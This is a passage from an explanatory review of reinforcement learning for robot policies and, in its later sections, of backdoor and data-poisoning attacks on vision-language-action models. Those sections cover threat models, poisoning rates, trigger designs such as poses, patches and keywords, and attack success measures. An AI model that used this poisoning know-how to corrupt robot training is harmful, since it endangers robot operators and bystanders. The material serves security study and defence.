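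As with the KL penalty, an action that never appears in the data keeps a probability of zero. New behaviour has to come from randomness in the policy or from a person stepping in, and Amin and colleagues call this limited exploration a weakness.

### What RECAP achieved

The main measure was throughput, the number of successes per hour, which increases with both speed and reliability. The table compares the final policy with the one fine-tuned only on demonstrations (step 2).

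| Task | Practice episodes without help | Episodes with corrections | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Up 50% |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |
| Boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Doubled |

On espresso and varied laundry, the failure rate also fell by about half. The final policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry, where the test item was a button-up shirt. Box throughput fell after the first round, then rose well above its starting point after the second.

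The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence for reinforcement learning, because that robot received no corrections. On the other tasks, the results don't show how much of the gain came from practice and how much from the operators.

Another experiment targeted a single error. Researchers laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the policy from step 2 to fold it incorrectly, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without any corrections, but its appendix lists 658 correction episodes among the experiment's data, so it is unclear whether practice alone removed the error.

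Amin and colleagues also tried two established alternatives on the T-shirt data. One gives actions with a higher advantage more weight during imitation, and the other, PPO, directly raises the probability of those actions in small steps. Both gave little or no improvement over the policy from step 2, even though they trained on data that RECAP had collected with better policies.

In longer runs, a robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π*0.6* (2025), adds that robots folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs had no comparison group, but they suggest that the policies can work outside a short test.

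### HIL-SERL: learning from corrections on the spot

RECAP collects hundreds of episodes before updating the policy, whereas HIL-SERL, the 2024 system that scored 100% on USB insertion, updates it while the robot practises. HIL-SERL trains a small network rather than a VLA, but several later systems have adopted its way of storing human corrections.

To create a reward for training, Luo and colleagues first steered the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, then trained a classifier to distinguish the two using camera images. This took around five minutes per task, and the classifier was usually more than 95% accurate. They then recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations and let the robot practise under the supervision of an operator, who could take over at any time with a hand controller.

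Like RLPD, HIL-SERL samples equally from a demonstration buffer and a practice buffer. Human corrections go into both buffers, while the robot's own steps go only into the practice buffer.

This rule gives corrections a lot of weight. If the demonstrations contain 2,000 steps, the corrections 1,000, and the practice buffer 50,000 including those corrections, training samples each corrected step about 18 times as often as each step the robot chose itself. But as in RLPD, there is no imitation term, so the corrections affect the policy only through the critic.

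Luo and colleagues reported an average success rate of 100% across all their tasks, compared with 49.7% for imitation policies, most of which trained on a similar number of corrections. Successful attempts took an average of 5.4 seconds, compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies. Extra demonstrations did not make up for a lack of corrections. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the system inserted a memory card in 48% of attempts and never fitted the car dashboard panel, although it learned to flip an object in a pan every time.

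Luo and colleagues advise operators to keep corrections short and specific. Repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task makes the critic's estimates too high, especially early in training. This is probably because the critic learns to value the situation before the takeover based on a success that the policy could not have achieved alone.

The method also requires a lot of human attention. When Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran HIL-SERL on five new tasks in *UniIntervene++*, the human intervention rate averaged 54% and the final success rate was 84%. Their own system learns when to hand control to one of two automatic helpers. One steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the other assembles a sequence of programmed movements. The system cut the human intervention rate to 0.77% and raised the success rate to 90%. The automatic corrections go into both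 buffers, as human ones do.

### RL tokens: a small network that edits a large one

The second method from Physical Intelligence applies this kind of fast learning to a VLA. Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned π0.6 on one to ten hours of demonstrations for each task. They then froze it and trained only a small policy network (the actor) and a small critic.

A VLA's internal description of a scene is too large for a small network to learn from quickly. Xu and colleagues therefore trained an extra module to compress it into a single vector, called the RL token. A second module has to reconstruct the description from that vector, which forces the vector to retain as much of it as possible.

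During practice, the frozen VLA looks at the scene and proposes a chunk of actions. The actor receives the first ten of them, along with the RL token and readings such as the position of the hand, and outputs its own version of those ten actions. It trains to minimise

L = −Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

where x is the actor's information about the situation, a is its chunk and ã is the VLA's proposal. The first term favours chunks that the critic rates highly. The second is a penalty for moving away from the proposal, and it quadruples when the distance doubles. The VLA therefore serves as a reference policy throughout practice. Unlike in residual learning, the actor outputs a complete set of actions, not a correction to add to the proposal.

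An actor with this loss could copy the proposal it receives, particularly before the critic has learned anything useful. To prevent this, training replaces the proposal with zeros in a random share of the examples, so the actor must also learn to produce actions by itself.

When an operator takes over, the replay buffer stores the operator's commands both as the action and in place of the VLA's proposal. Judging from the loss, these corrections therefore give the critic experience, as in HIL-SERL, and also become the movement that the actor is trained to stay close to on those steps.

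The actor handles only the hardest part of each task. The VLA picks up the cable and brings it to the port, and then a person decides when to switch to the actor. At the end of training, the VLA can learn to make that decision itself.

On the Ethernet task, training took two hours in total and used just 15 minutes of robot data, according to Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026). The median length of an insertion was:

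| Controller | Median steps | Time at 50 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 228 | 4.6 s |
| Human teleoperation | 146 | 2.9 s |
| VLA with trained actor | 66 | 1.3 s |

These figures cover the insertion only. The VLA already succeeded reliably at that stage, so the improvement was mostly in speed. On harder tasks, reliability improved too. Success at driving a small screw rose from 20% to 65%. Success rates were lower when the robot did the whole task, because the VLA sometimes made mistakes before the actor took control.

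Removing the penalty on distance from the VLA's proposal reduced throughput on the Ethernet task more than any other change. Replacing the RL token with the output of a standard image-recognition network halved throughput. HIL-SERL failed to learn the task effectively from the same amount of data. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its one-step actions, because at 50 steps a second, a single reward at the end has to influence hundreds of separate decisions. Grouping actions into chunks of ten reduces a 250-step insertion to 25 decisions.

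*eRLT* (2026), a later paper, also trains small modules around a frozen VLA. It found that using only some of the VLA's internal vectors can work better than using all of them, although the best choice of vectors differs between tasks.

*Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) addresses the delay while a large model computes. If a VLA takes 0.1 seconds and the robot acts 20 times a second, its actions are about three steps out of date when they begin. In their system, the VLA proposes several chunks of actions in advance, a small network adjusts each one to the latest observation, and a critic chooses the best. With at most ten minutes of practice per task and no human corrections, average success on four fast-moving tasks, including balancing a ball and kicking in table football, rose from 42% to 97%. The VLA also keeps learning,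 but only by imitating demonstrations and recorded practice.

### FORCE: preparing the critic before practice

Each method so far needs something to stop an inaccurate critic from ruining a good starting policy. RECAP imitates labelled data, and RL tokens penalise distance from the VLA. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *FORCE*, concentrated on the critic itself. Their recipe has three stages:

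1. **Train on demonstrations.** The policy learns from a mixture of imitation and the critic's estimates. Training lowers the critic's estimates for actions that the demonstrators didn't take, but not below the value of the demonstrators' own behaviour.
2. **Warm up.** The robot makes a small number of attempts with this policy, and training continues on the demonstrations and attempts together. The critic learns from all the attempts, while the policy imitates only the successful ones.
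3. **Practise.** The robot collects more attempts, and each batch comes half from an expert buffer and half from a practice buffer. The expert buffer holds the earlier data plus every new success.

Before full practice begins, the warm-up stage trains the critic on what happens in situations that the policy itself reaches. This could resolve the disagreement between XQCfD and *Rainbow-DemoRL* over whether to pretrain the critic. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the warm-up in simulation, performance dropped as soon as practice started.

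In the third stage, FORCE also uses the critic to choose what to imitate. For each situation in the practice buffer, the policy suggests several actions. Suppose the critic rates four suggestions at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the action the robot originally took at 0.2. The suggestions average 0.4, which is higher than the original action's score, so the policy trains to imitate the two above-average suggestions, with more weight on the better one. If the original action had scored above 0.4, the policy would imitate it instead.

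The loss in the paper's method section trains the policy to imitate every action in the expert buffer, although the abstract describes the critic as a filter for expert data too. Both good and bad demonstrations therefore keep influencing the policy until training ends, but a separate term in the loss rewards actions with a high Q-value.

On six real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and opening a drawer, average success rose from 48.3% before practice to 98.3% after it, with no human corrections. A policy trained only by cloning scored 45.0%. The average attempt shortened from 115 steps to 39. In simulation, FORCE averaged 82% success when it started from the VLA Octo, compared with 71% for the best competing method.

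### Should robots practise in the real world or in simulation?

All these systems need physical robots for practice, and most of them need people to reset objects, judge attempts or step in. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026), Vedder argued that this will not scale, and considers it untenable for people to correct a robot on every new task until it becomes reliable. Vedder expects robot learning to follow the path of language models, with very large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. Developers would build simulated versions of real scenes, train the robot in them and transfer what it learned to the physical robot.

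Vedder cites OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as evidence that the first half of this path is under way. The model's pretraining included first-person video and recordings of teleoperated robots, and it can control robots on basic tasks without further training.

*Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021) lists the usual reasons for training robots in simulation: experiments are easier to repeat, a learning robot can't hurt anyone, and nobody has to maintain thousands of machines as they wear out. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) adds that a developer can turn one physical task into many controllable variations. World Labs has a commercial interest in simulation, having just acquired a company that builds such simulations.

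Walking is the clearest success. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes how the company Figure trained a humanoid to walk in simulation. Figure says it then transferred the policy to a real robot without changes.

Robots that walk are often trained in the reverse order, with reinforcement learning first and imitation second. Course slides from Stanford (2026) describe a common recipe. A "teacher" policy first learns by reinforcement learning, using information that only a simulator can provide, such as the exact friction of the ground. A "student" policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only the sensors that the real robot has, so the demonstrations come from another network rather than a person.

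Lee notes that simulation works less well for many other tasks. The obstacle is the sim-to-real gap, which Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* defines as the mismatch between what a simulator predicts an action will do and what it really does. Small mismatches matter most when a robot touches things. In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, Hughes (2026) tested a policy that had been trained to pick up objects in simulation under deliberately varied conditions. When the real table was 6 millimetres higher than expected, a robot with a rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. With a flexible gripper, the same policy lifted the object in 63.3% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 16.7%, so better hardware can make up for part of the gap.

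Physical Intelligence argues that robots should learn from real work. Robots in use make mistakes that nobody would think to simulate, and the company thinks the robots' own experience could become the largest source of training data. The RL token results and those of Dong and colleagues also weaken the argument that real practice is too slow, since 10 to 15 minutes of data was sometimes enough.

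But those results came from narrow skills, each of which needed its own practice. They don't resolve Vedder's objection, which is about the human effort of repeating this for thousands of tasks. No one in this debate has shown that simulation can produce a general-purpose robot precise enough to insert a plug, either. The two approaches could work together, with simulation providing variety and a short period of real practice correcting the simulator's errors, but this is an inference from their separate strengths, not a result from these studies.

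## Who could corrupt a robot's training, and at which point?

A robot's policy depends on its developer and many other people, who may record demonstrations, publish pretrained models, correct the robot during practice or judge its attempts. Security researchers analyse what any of them could do by writing a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, what they know and what they can change. The US standards agency NIST classifies attacks on AI systems similarly, according to the OECD.

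### From the teleoperator to the deployed robot

The table follows the data from the first recording to the working robot.

| Who | What they could change |
|---|---|
| Hired or volunteer demonstrator | The movements, the objects in view and the robot's starting pose |
| Contributor to a public dataset | Any image, instruction or action in the uploaded files |
| Publisher of a checkpoint (a saved set of network weights) | The weights, and so potentially any behaviour |
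| Customer of a hosted fine-tuning service | The uploaded data |
| Provider of that service | The training procedure and the resulting weights |
| Operator who corrects the robot | The corrective actions, and when each takeover starts and ends |
| Person who labels attempts | Which attempts count as successes |
| Anyone with access to the workspace or cameras | What the robot senses, during training or afterwards |

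Demonstrators have the most direct access, but a customer can easily spot dangerous recordings. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers a data supplier whose recordings look safe and would train a safe policy. This supplier alters only the video, by amounts too small to see. The harm comes when the customer produces extra training data by feeding the video to a world model, a network that generates what a robot's cameras would show. The altered frames cause the world model to generate dangerous demonstrations or false consequences of actions. Rathbun and colleagues planted a backdoor in a reinforcement learning policy this way, but gave only a proof of concept for VLAs. Their attacker needs the world model's weights, which are available if the customer uses a public model.

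Contributors to public datasets could corrupt a robot's training without any contact with the victim. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who posts a poisoned dataset online and knows nothing about the models that others will train on it. The attacker in *State Backdoor* (2026) also alters only the training data, and uses the robot's starting pose as the trigger.

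Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, estimated how many episodes an attacker would have to poison on LeRobot, a platform where hobbyists and laboratories share recordings. Its community collection had 481 datasets with about 22,900 episodes, so poisoning 1% would take about 230. Their experiment used three poisoned episodes and 320 clean ones, which is also about 1%, but they don't know whether that share would work at the larger scale.

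A company that trains a model for someone else has more control. In the threat model of *BadVLA* (2025), it can change the data, the loss and the optimisation method, but not the network's architecture or how the customer uses the robot. Anyone who downloads a checkpoint must similarly trust its publisher.

Hosted fine-tuning makes this arrangement more common. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a test version of such a service, the Pi API, in October. Customers upload recordings, Physical Intelligence fine-tunes a model on its own infrastructure, and the robots use the fine-tuned model through a hosted connection. A customer could unknowingly upload recordings that someone else had poisoned, and must also trust the provider with the training. These are general risks of outsourcing, not known weaknesses of the Pi API.

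Reinforcement learning adds corrections and rewards to the data an attacker could corrupt. When the training happens on physical robots, an ordinary operator seems to have the access needed to do this. In RECAP, people mark each episode as a success or failure, and every human correction counts as good. HIL-SERL puts corrections into both of its buffers. The operator's ability to corrupt training is an inference from how these two systems work, not a measured attack. Rathbun and colleagues argue that most attacks on reinforcement learning need deep access to the system, because the attacker has to alter the reward or the simulated environment, but this seems to understate the risk for physical robots. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, lists insiders and crowdsourced labelling as routes for poisoning AI in general.

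Someone who supplies a third-party policy could also corrupt training. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the attacker provides a policy that a developer uses during reinforcement learning. The policy poisons the data using only its permitted interactions with the environment. The attack corrupted 3% of the data, and its success rate peaked above 90%.

### Four kinds of bad data

Bad data often has an innocent cause. If some of a developer's 100 demonstrations of inserting a plug are bad, the training algorithm treats them the same way whether the cause was a mistake or an attack.

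Some demonstrations may be made in good faith but still be poor. For example, a tired demonstrator might press down whenever the prongs catch on the rim. Because this error recurs in the same situation, the policy can learn to repeat it.

Random corruption is unrelated to the task. A camera might drop frames in five recordings, or a faulty sensor might add noise to the hand's position. Because the errors have no consistent direction, they should partly average out in training, but enough of them will still harm the policy.

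Someone might deliberately poison the training data to lower a policy's general performance, for example by supplying demonstrations that end a few millimetres short of the socket. The policy then fails more often in normal use, so a developer who tests it should notice a problem, even without finding the cause.

A backdoor leaves normal performance largely intact and changes the policy's behaviour only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be an object, an image patch, a phrase or a robot pose. If ten of the recordings show the robot dropping the plug while a red cup is on the table, the trained policy may insert plugs reliably until a red cup appears, and testing without the cup would not reveal this. To exploit the backdoor, the attacker has to influence the training and later get a red cup onto the table, though someone else could also put one there by accident.

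An attempt to plant a backdoor can damage a policy even when the trigger is absent. As a baseline for its own method, *BadVLA* trained OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, on data in which some images had a visual trigger added and were paired with random actions. The resulting policy never completed a task, with or without the trigger.

Clean-label poisoning alters the observations but leaves the demonstrator's actions unchanged. For example, an attacker could add a small green square to the images from moments when the demonstrator opens the gripper. The network may associate the square with opening the gripper, and open it at the wrong time when the square appears. A reviewer who checks only the movements would find nothing wrong, because every movement is genuine. The poisoned demonstrations of Zhou and colleagues are not clean-label, because people recorded the robot moving the trigger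 object while the instruction still named the original task. A reviewer who compared the recording with the instruction could notice the mismatch.

### Attacks on a finished policy

An attacker can also mislead a policy that was trained on clean data. In *How vulnerable is my policy?*, Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can read but not change a trained policy's weights, and who slightly alters the camera images while the robot works.

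The study compared five behaviour cloning algorithms. Three are explicit, meaning the network directly outputs an action or probabilities for several actions. These are plain behaviour cloning, LSTM-GMM (which adds memory) and VQ-BET (which chooses from a learned set of movements). The other two are implicit and reach an action in many small steps. Implicit Behavior Cloning (IBC) scores many candidate actions and searches for the best. Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a sequence of actions.

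The table shows how often each policy lifted a cube in simulation. The attacker used either one fixed pattern for all images or a new pattern for each image.

| Algorithm | No attack | Random noise | Fixed pattern | New pattern per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 100% | 96% | 0% | 48% |
| LSTM-GMM | 100% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| VQ-BET | 100% | 98% | 0% | 8% |
| IBC | 95% | 80% | 64% | 21% |
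| Diffusion Policy | 100% | 100% | 0% | 25% |

Random noise did little harm, while patterns designed to mislead a particular policy often stopped it completely. A robot that copes with ordinary sensor noise may therefore still be easy to attack.

Patil and colleagues concluded that the implicit algorithms were more robust than the explicit ones, and that Diffusion Policy was the most robust of the five. The table supports this only in part, since Diffusion Policy fell to 25% or 0%, and plain cloning did better against new patterns. Diffusion Policy's advantage is clearer against patterns designed for other algorithms. None of those reduced its success at lifting the cube, whereas LSTM-GMM fell to between 0% and 50%. One likely reason is that Diffusion Policy carries out several actions before receiving new images, so it receives fewer altered ones. It became less robust when the researchers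 gave it new images more often.

A standard defence, randomised smoothing, averages the policy's outputs over several noisy copies of an image. With new patterns for each image, it raised Diffusion Policy's success at lifting from 25% to 98%. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the score rose only from 23% to 24%. Patil and colleagues suggest that averaging can produce a bad action here because the task often has several good ones.

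An attack of this kind lasts only as long as the images are altered, whereas a backdoor stays in the weights.

### What counts as a successful attack?

Backdoor studies usually report how often the policy completes its task without the trigger and how often it does so with the trigger. They also report an attack success rate, but they define it differently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, used three definitions, depending on the attack:

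- the robot fails its task
- the arm stays still throughout the attempt
- the robot completes a sequence of actions that the attacker chose

In tests on a real arm, one attack scored 42.5% by the first definition, another 20% by the second and a third 50% by the last. Because the definitions differ, these scores cannot be used to rank the attacks. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) takes another approach, testing 100 individual moments from recordings and separately assessing whole movements. A policy might output the attacker's action at one moment and still not complete the attacker's task.

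Another problem with counting failures is that robots also fail without being attacked. Bühler and Schutera's unpoisoned policy placed a toy brick correctly in about 50% of attempts. Adding the trigger word "!Imperio" to the instruction reduced this to 27.8%. By the first definition, the attack success rate was therefore 72.2% without any poisoning.

*BadVLA* uses a formula that corrects for this:

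ASR = (1 − S_trigger / B_trigger) × (S_clean / B_clean), capped at 100%

S is the success rate of the poisoned policy and B is that of an unpoisoned one, each measured with the trigger or without it ("clean"). The first factor is the share of triggered successes that the poisoning removed, and the second is the share of normal performance that it preserved. After Bühler and Schutera added a single poisoned episode, success with the trigger word fell from 27.8% to 6.7%, while success without it stayed at about 50%. The formula gives 1 − 6.7/27.8, or 76%, whereas simply counting failures gives 93%. For the policy that never completed a task, the formula gives zero, because the policy also failed without the trigger.

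Even this formula doesn't cover what the robot does instead of its task. With one poisoned episode, Bühler and Schutera's policy still moved the robot roughly as normal, but too imprecisely to place the brick reliably. With three, it moved the robot to the fixed pose they had chosen.

Zhou and colleagues measured both outcomes, and so did Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*. In each test below, the attacker wanted the robot to pick up a trigger object and put it in a particular place. The first three rows come from the same set of simulated tasks.

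| Test | Share of demonstrations poisoned | Robot failed its task | Robot reached the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, OpenVLA | 10% | 99.5% | 57.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues, π0 | 10% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Huang and colleagues' version of Zhou's attack, OpenVLA | 1% | 95.8% | 3.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' own attack, real arm | About 1% | 90% | 57.5% |

The first three attacks look almost equally strong when measured by failures, but their rates of reaching the attacker's goal range from 3.2% to 95.1%. The third test used a different trigger object and goal, so the lower poisoning rate may not explain the whole drop from the first. The attacker's goal is a task with several steps, and the robot has to learn it from a few demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues tested the weaker attacks on two other VLAs, the robots nearly always approached the trigger object but often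 failed while moving or placing it.

The last row covers 80 attempts with the trigger present. The robot failed its task in 72 of them. In 46 of those failures it reached the attacker's goal, and in the other 26 it did not. Without the trigger, the same policy failed 32 of 80 attempts, and a policy trained only on clean data failed 30, so ordinary mistakes could account for many of the 26. They are much less likely to explain the 46, because reaching the attacker's goal required placing a blue cup on a plate without grasping any of the objects in the original task.

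### Has anyone poisoned a real robot's training data?

As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of an attacker corrupting a robot's training. The real-robot results above come from researchers who poisoned their own policies. Outside robotics, INSS lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users taught to post abusive messages in 2016, among the prominent real-world cases of data poisoning.

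News reports about robot "backdoors" can be misleading, because the word also means a hidden way to log in to a device. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) describes a remote-access service on Unitree's Go1 robot dogs, which did not involve training data. Anyone who found the service could see the robots' locations, watch their cameras, and control any robot that still had its default password. Two researchers discovered the flaw and confirmed it on their own robots.

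The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A learned backdoor has no noticeable effect until its trigger appears, and even then the owner might mistake the result for an ordinary failure.

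## What do poisoned demonstrations do when a robot only imitates?

Behaviour cloning learns only from recorded demonstrations. Its loss measures how far the policy's output is from the demonstrated action, so training can't show that the action was a mistake. If a false cue always accompanies a certain action, relying on it lowers the loss just as relying on a true cue does. Researchers have used this to plant backdoors by poisoning between about 1% and 20% of a policy's demonstrations. Most of the resulting policies worked almost normally until the trigger cue appeared.

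### How a network learns a false cue

Networks learn false cues even when nobody plants them. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the VLA π0 on recordings that always paired each of two instructions with its own camera position. When they then gave the second instruction with the camera in the first instruction's position, the robot carried out the first task. Both the instruction and the camera position had predicted the right action throughout training, and the network relied on the camera position.

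They also calculated how strongly an irrelevant factor can give away the task. For a dataset made of two equal parts that have no tasks or camera positions in common, the result is

strength of the false correlation = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety (entropy, in bits) of the tasks and camera positions within each part. If each part has a single task and a single camera position, C is 0 and the strength is 1, so the camera position identifies the task perfectly. With four equally common tasks and four equally common positions in each part, C is 8 and the strength falls to a third.

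A trigger is a false cue that an attacker has made as reliable as possible. Clean data cannot easily correct it because no clean recording contains the trigger. Good demonstrations from similar situations can offset an ordinary bad one, but only the poisoned demonstrations show the robot what to do when the trigger is present. This probably explains why an attacker needs to poison only a small share of the demonstrations.

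Testing the policy on more recordings of the same kind doesn't reveal the problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes Atari policies whose screen input included the previous action. They predicted an expert's actions on unseen recordings almost perfectly, but played worse because they relied on the displayed action. Changing the data can help if a developer knows what to look for. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot learned to pull a book from a shelf using recordings in which each of two pulling motions was more common with a different background colour. Removing demonstrations that strengthened this link raised the robot's success rate to 84%.

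### Poisoning a driving policy

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tested clean-label poisoning on a simulated racing car. The policy receives a 96-by-96-pixel overhead image of the track and picks one of five actions: accelerate, brake, steer left, steer right or do nothing. The demonstrations came from an agent trained to drive by reinforcement learning.

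The attacker can edit the images in the dataset but has no access to the network trained on them. In the main experiment, the attacker added a 3 × 3 pixel red square to the corner of 5% of the images in which the demonstrator accelerated. The edited images made up 2.31% of the dataset.

| Patch in the training images | Normal reward | Policy accelerates when it sees the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 841 | 31% |
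| Red square | 839 | 96% |
| Fixed pattern of noise | 837 | 80% |

These are averages over ten training runs. The two-point gap in reward between the clean and red-square policies is about what chance would produce, so the backdoor can't be detected from the reward.

The patch worked even though the network could already use the track to predict acceleration in those images. Judging from the percentages, the demonstrator accelerated in about 46% of all images but in every image with the patch. Suppose, for illustration, that the network gives acceleration a probability of 0.7 based on the track alone. The usual loss for that image is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. Relying on the patch as well can reduce the loss almost to zero, so training would strengthen the link between patch and action.

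Enlarging the patch beyond about 5 × 5 pixels added little control. The less conspicuous noise pattern required more poisoned images, and gave nearly complete control when it was in 20% to 25% of the acceleration images. Normal reward held up until the red square was in 70% to 80% of those images, and collapsed at 100%. Kalra and colleagues attribute the collapse to unstable training. A simpler explanation is that at 100% the training data contained no examples of acceleration without the patch, so the network had little basis for accelerating when the patch was absent.

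### Why a few well-timed triggers do so much damage

In a second experiment, the attacker could show the patch at most 100 times per drive. The table gives the average reward over 100 drives.

| Patch | No attack | 100 random moments | 100 chosen moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 833 | 795 | −4,732 |
| Noise | 858 | 842 | 577 |

The attacker chose moments when the policy was almost certain of some action other than accelerating. Near-certainty suggests that only one action will work, as in a sharp bend. (The paper's conclusion refers to moments of high uncertainty, but its method selects moments of low uncertainty.)

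Compounding error explains most of the difference. On a straight stretch, the patch makes the car accelerate when it would probably have accelerated anyway, and the demonstrations still cover the next image. In a bend, accelerating instead of steering takes the car off the track, where the demonstrations probably include few images, so the errors can continue after the attacker has used all 100 triggers. The chosen moments probably also come in runs, since a policy that gives a high probability to steering left in one image usually does so in the next. The car would then have no time to recover between triggers.

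The average score of −4,732 is good evidence that the car often failed to recover, but it doesn't show much about how far or how often the car left the track. According to Gymnasium's *Car Racing* documentation, which describes the current version of this simulator, the car loses 0.1 points per step and another 100 if it drives far off the track, which ends the episode. Episodes also end after 1,000 steps, so under these rules none can score below about −200. The experiment must have used longer episodes or applied the penalty repeatedly. The standard error of 1,179 also implies that scores varied enormously between drives, and a minority of extremely bad ones may account for much of the average.

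These results come from one simulator with five possible actions. A robot arm's policy usually outputs continuous movements, and human demonstrators are less consistent than a trained agent. The attacker also had to insert the patch into the camera image and needed the policy's action probabilities to time it well. Kalra and colleagues suggest that a physical object could replace the patch, but did not test one.

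### Making a VLA carry out a different task

Li and colleagues tried to make a VLA carry out a whole task of the attacker's choice, rather than a single action such as accelerating. Their attack, BackdoorVLA, is part of the *AttackVLA* benchmark and poisons 4% of the demonstrations. Each poisoned demonstration contains a particular object and has a particular phrase in its instruction, but the recorded movements are for another task. Because the actions don't match the instruction, this is not clean-label poisoning.

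| Model and setting | Normal task completed, no trigger | Attacker's task completed, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 87.6% | 75.4% |
| SpatialVLA, simulation | 61.0% | 51.6% |
| π0-fast, simulation | 75.5% | 48.2% |
| π0-fast, real arm | 60.0% | 50.0% |

For the real-arm test, the researchers trained two poisoned policies whose normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate. When a blue cube was on the table and the instruction contained the phrase, one policy was supposed to throw a piece of fried chicken in the bin and the other to put it on the plate. The table gives the average of their results. The robot completed its normal task only 60% of the time, so many of the failed attacks may reflect its general unreliability.

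The attack was weakest on the longest simulated tasks, where its success rate averaged 28% across the three models. Li and colleagues think there were too few poisoned demonstrations to cover all the variations of these tasks. Against OpenVLA, the average success rate rose from 61% with 2% poison to 75% with 4%, but only to 76% with 10%. A better-designed attack can work with less poison. Huang and colleagues averaged 78.2% across four VLAs with 1%.

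A phrase alone worked as a trigger 67% of the time on average, compared with 46% for an object alone and 58% for both together. The phrase probably did better than the object because it is identical every time, while an object's appearance changes with its position and the camera angle. A simpler backdoor in the same benchmark, intended to leave the arm idle with its gripper open, fits this explanation. It worked in 94% of simulated attempts on π0-fast when the trigger was a red dot in the image, but in 20% of attempts on the real arm, where the trigger was a blue cube.

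### Using the arm's pose as the trigger

The trigger in *State Backdoor* is a small change to the arm's starting pose, which has the advantage that joint angles don't depend on lighting or camera position. The researchers poisoned 10% of the demonstrations for each of five tasks, including opening a drawer and inserting a peg. In the poisoned demonstrations, the arm starts in the altered pose and every action is the reverse of the correct one.

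They tested five models on a real arm, the inexpensive SO-101: OpenVLA, π0, SmolVLA and two smaller imitation policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy. From the usual starting pose, the poisoned policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of attempts, at most four percentage points below unpoisoned ones. From the altered pose, they failed in 90% to 98% of attempts. The paper's version of *BadVLA*, which uses a visible trigger, made policies on the real arm fail in only 54% to 76% of attempts when the trigger was present. In simulation, where lighting and camera position vary less, the two attacks worked about equally well.

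The paper gives no failure rate for unpoisoned policies that start from the altered pose, so some of the failures attributed to the attack may be due to the unfamiliar start. Some of the simulation figures also don't fit the paper's definition of attack success as the share of triggered attempts that fail. By that definition, ACT would have failed the longest tasks less often with the trigger (46% of attempts) than without it (52%).

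The attack in the study worked better when the poisoned movements were consistent. When the poisoned demonstrations contained random movements instead of reversed ones, SmolVLA's attack rate on the five tasks dropped from about 90% to about 71%, and its normal success rate dropped from about 91% to 75%. The researchers attribute this to random actions looking like outliers, whereas reversed actions follow a rule that the network can learn.

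*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, from November 2026, combined a pose trigger with other conditions and poisoned 20% of the demonstrations. One design requires the pose and a faint pattern in the camera image, a second requires the pose and a bracketed keyword in the instruction, and a third requires all three. In the designs with a keyword, a different keyword switches the backdoor off even if the physical triggers are still there. The study's term for these attacks is "suppression-aware". The main tests measured how often SmolVLA's first predicted action was close to the attacker's in 100 frames from unseen recordings.

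| Conditions for activation | Sorting cubes | Picking and placing a brick |
|---|---|---|
| Pose and image pattern | 79% | 43% |
| Pose and keyword | 67% | 66% |
| Pose, image pattern and keyword | 71% | 63% |

The policies never produced the attacker's action on clean frames, and they completed 83% to 91% of clean test episodes. The attacker's action also never appeared with the second keyword, which served as the off switch. The first design was less selective. On the brick task, part of the trigger produced the attacker's action in 46% of frames, at least as often as the full trigger.

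The network had evidently learned to recognize the keyword by its appearance rather than its meaning. In the keyword tests, ordinary phrases with the same meaning, such as "attack now", never activated the backdoor, but an unrelated word in the same brackets activated it in 48% of frames.

With OpenVLA, the attacks had success rates between 24% and 55% on four sets of simulated tasks. OpenVLA doesn't receive joint angles, so the researchers wrote the pose into the instruction as text. These results therefore don't show whether a trigger based on the robot's actual pose would work. The study also has no results from a real robot. The arm in its photographs is making scripted movements to illustrate the idea, not acting on a poisoned policy.

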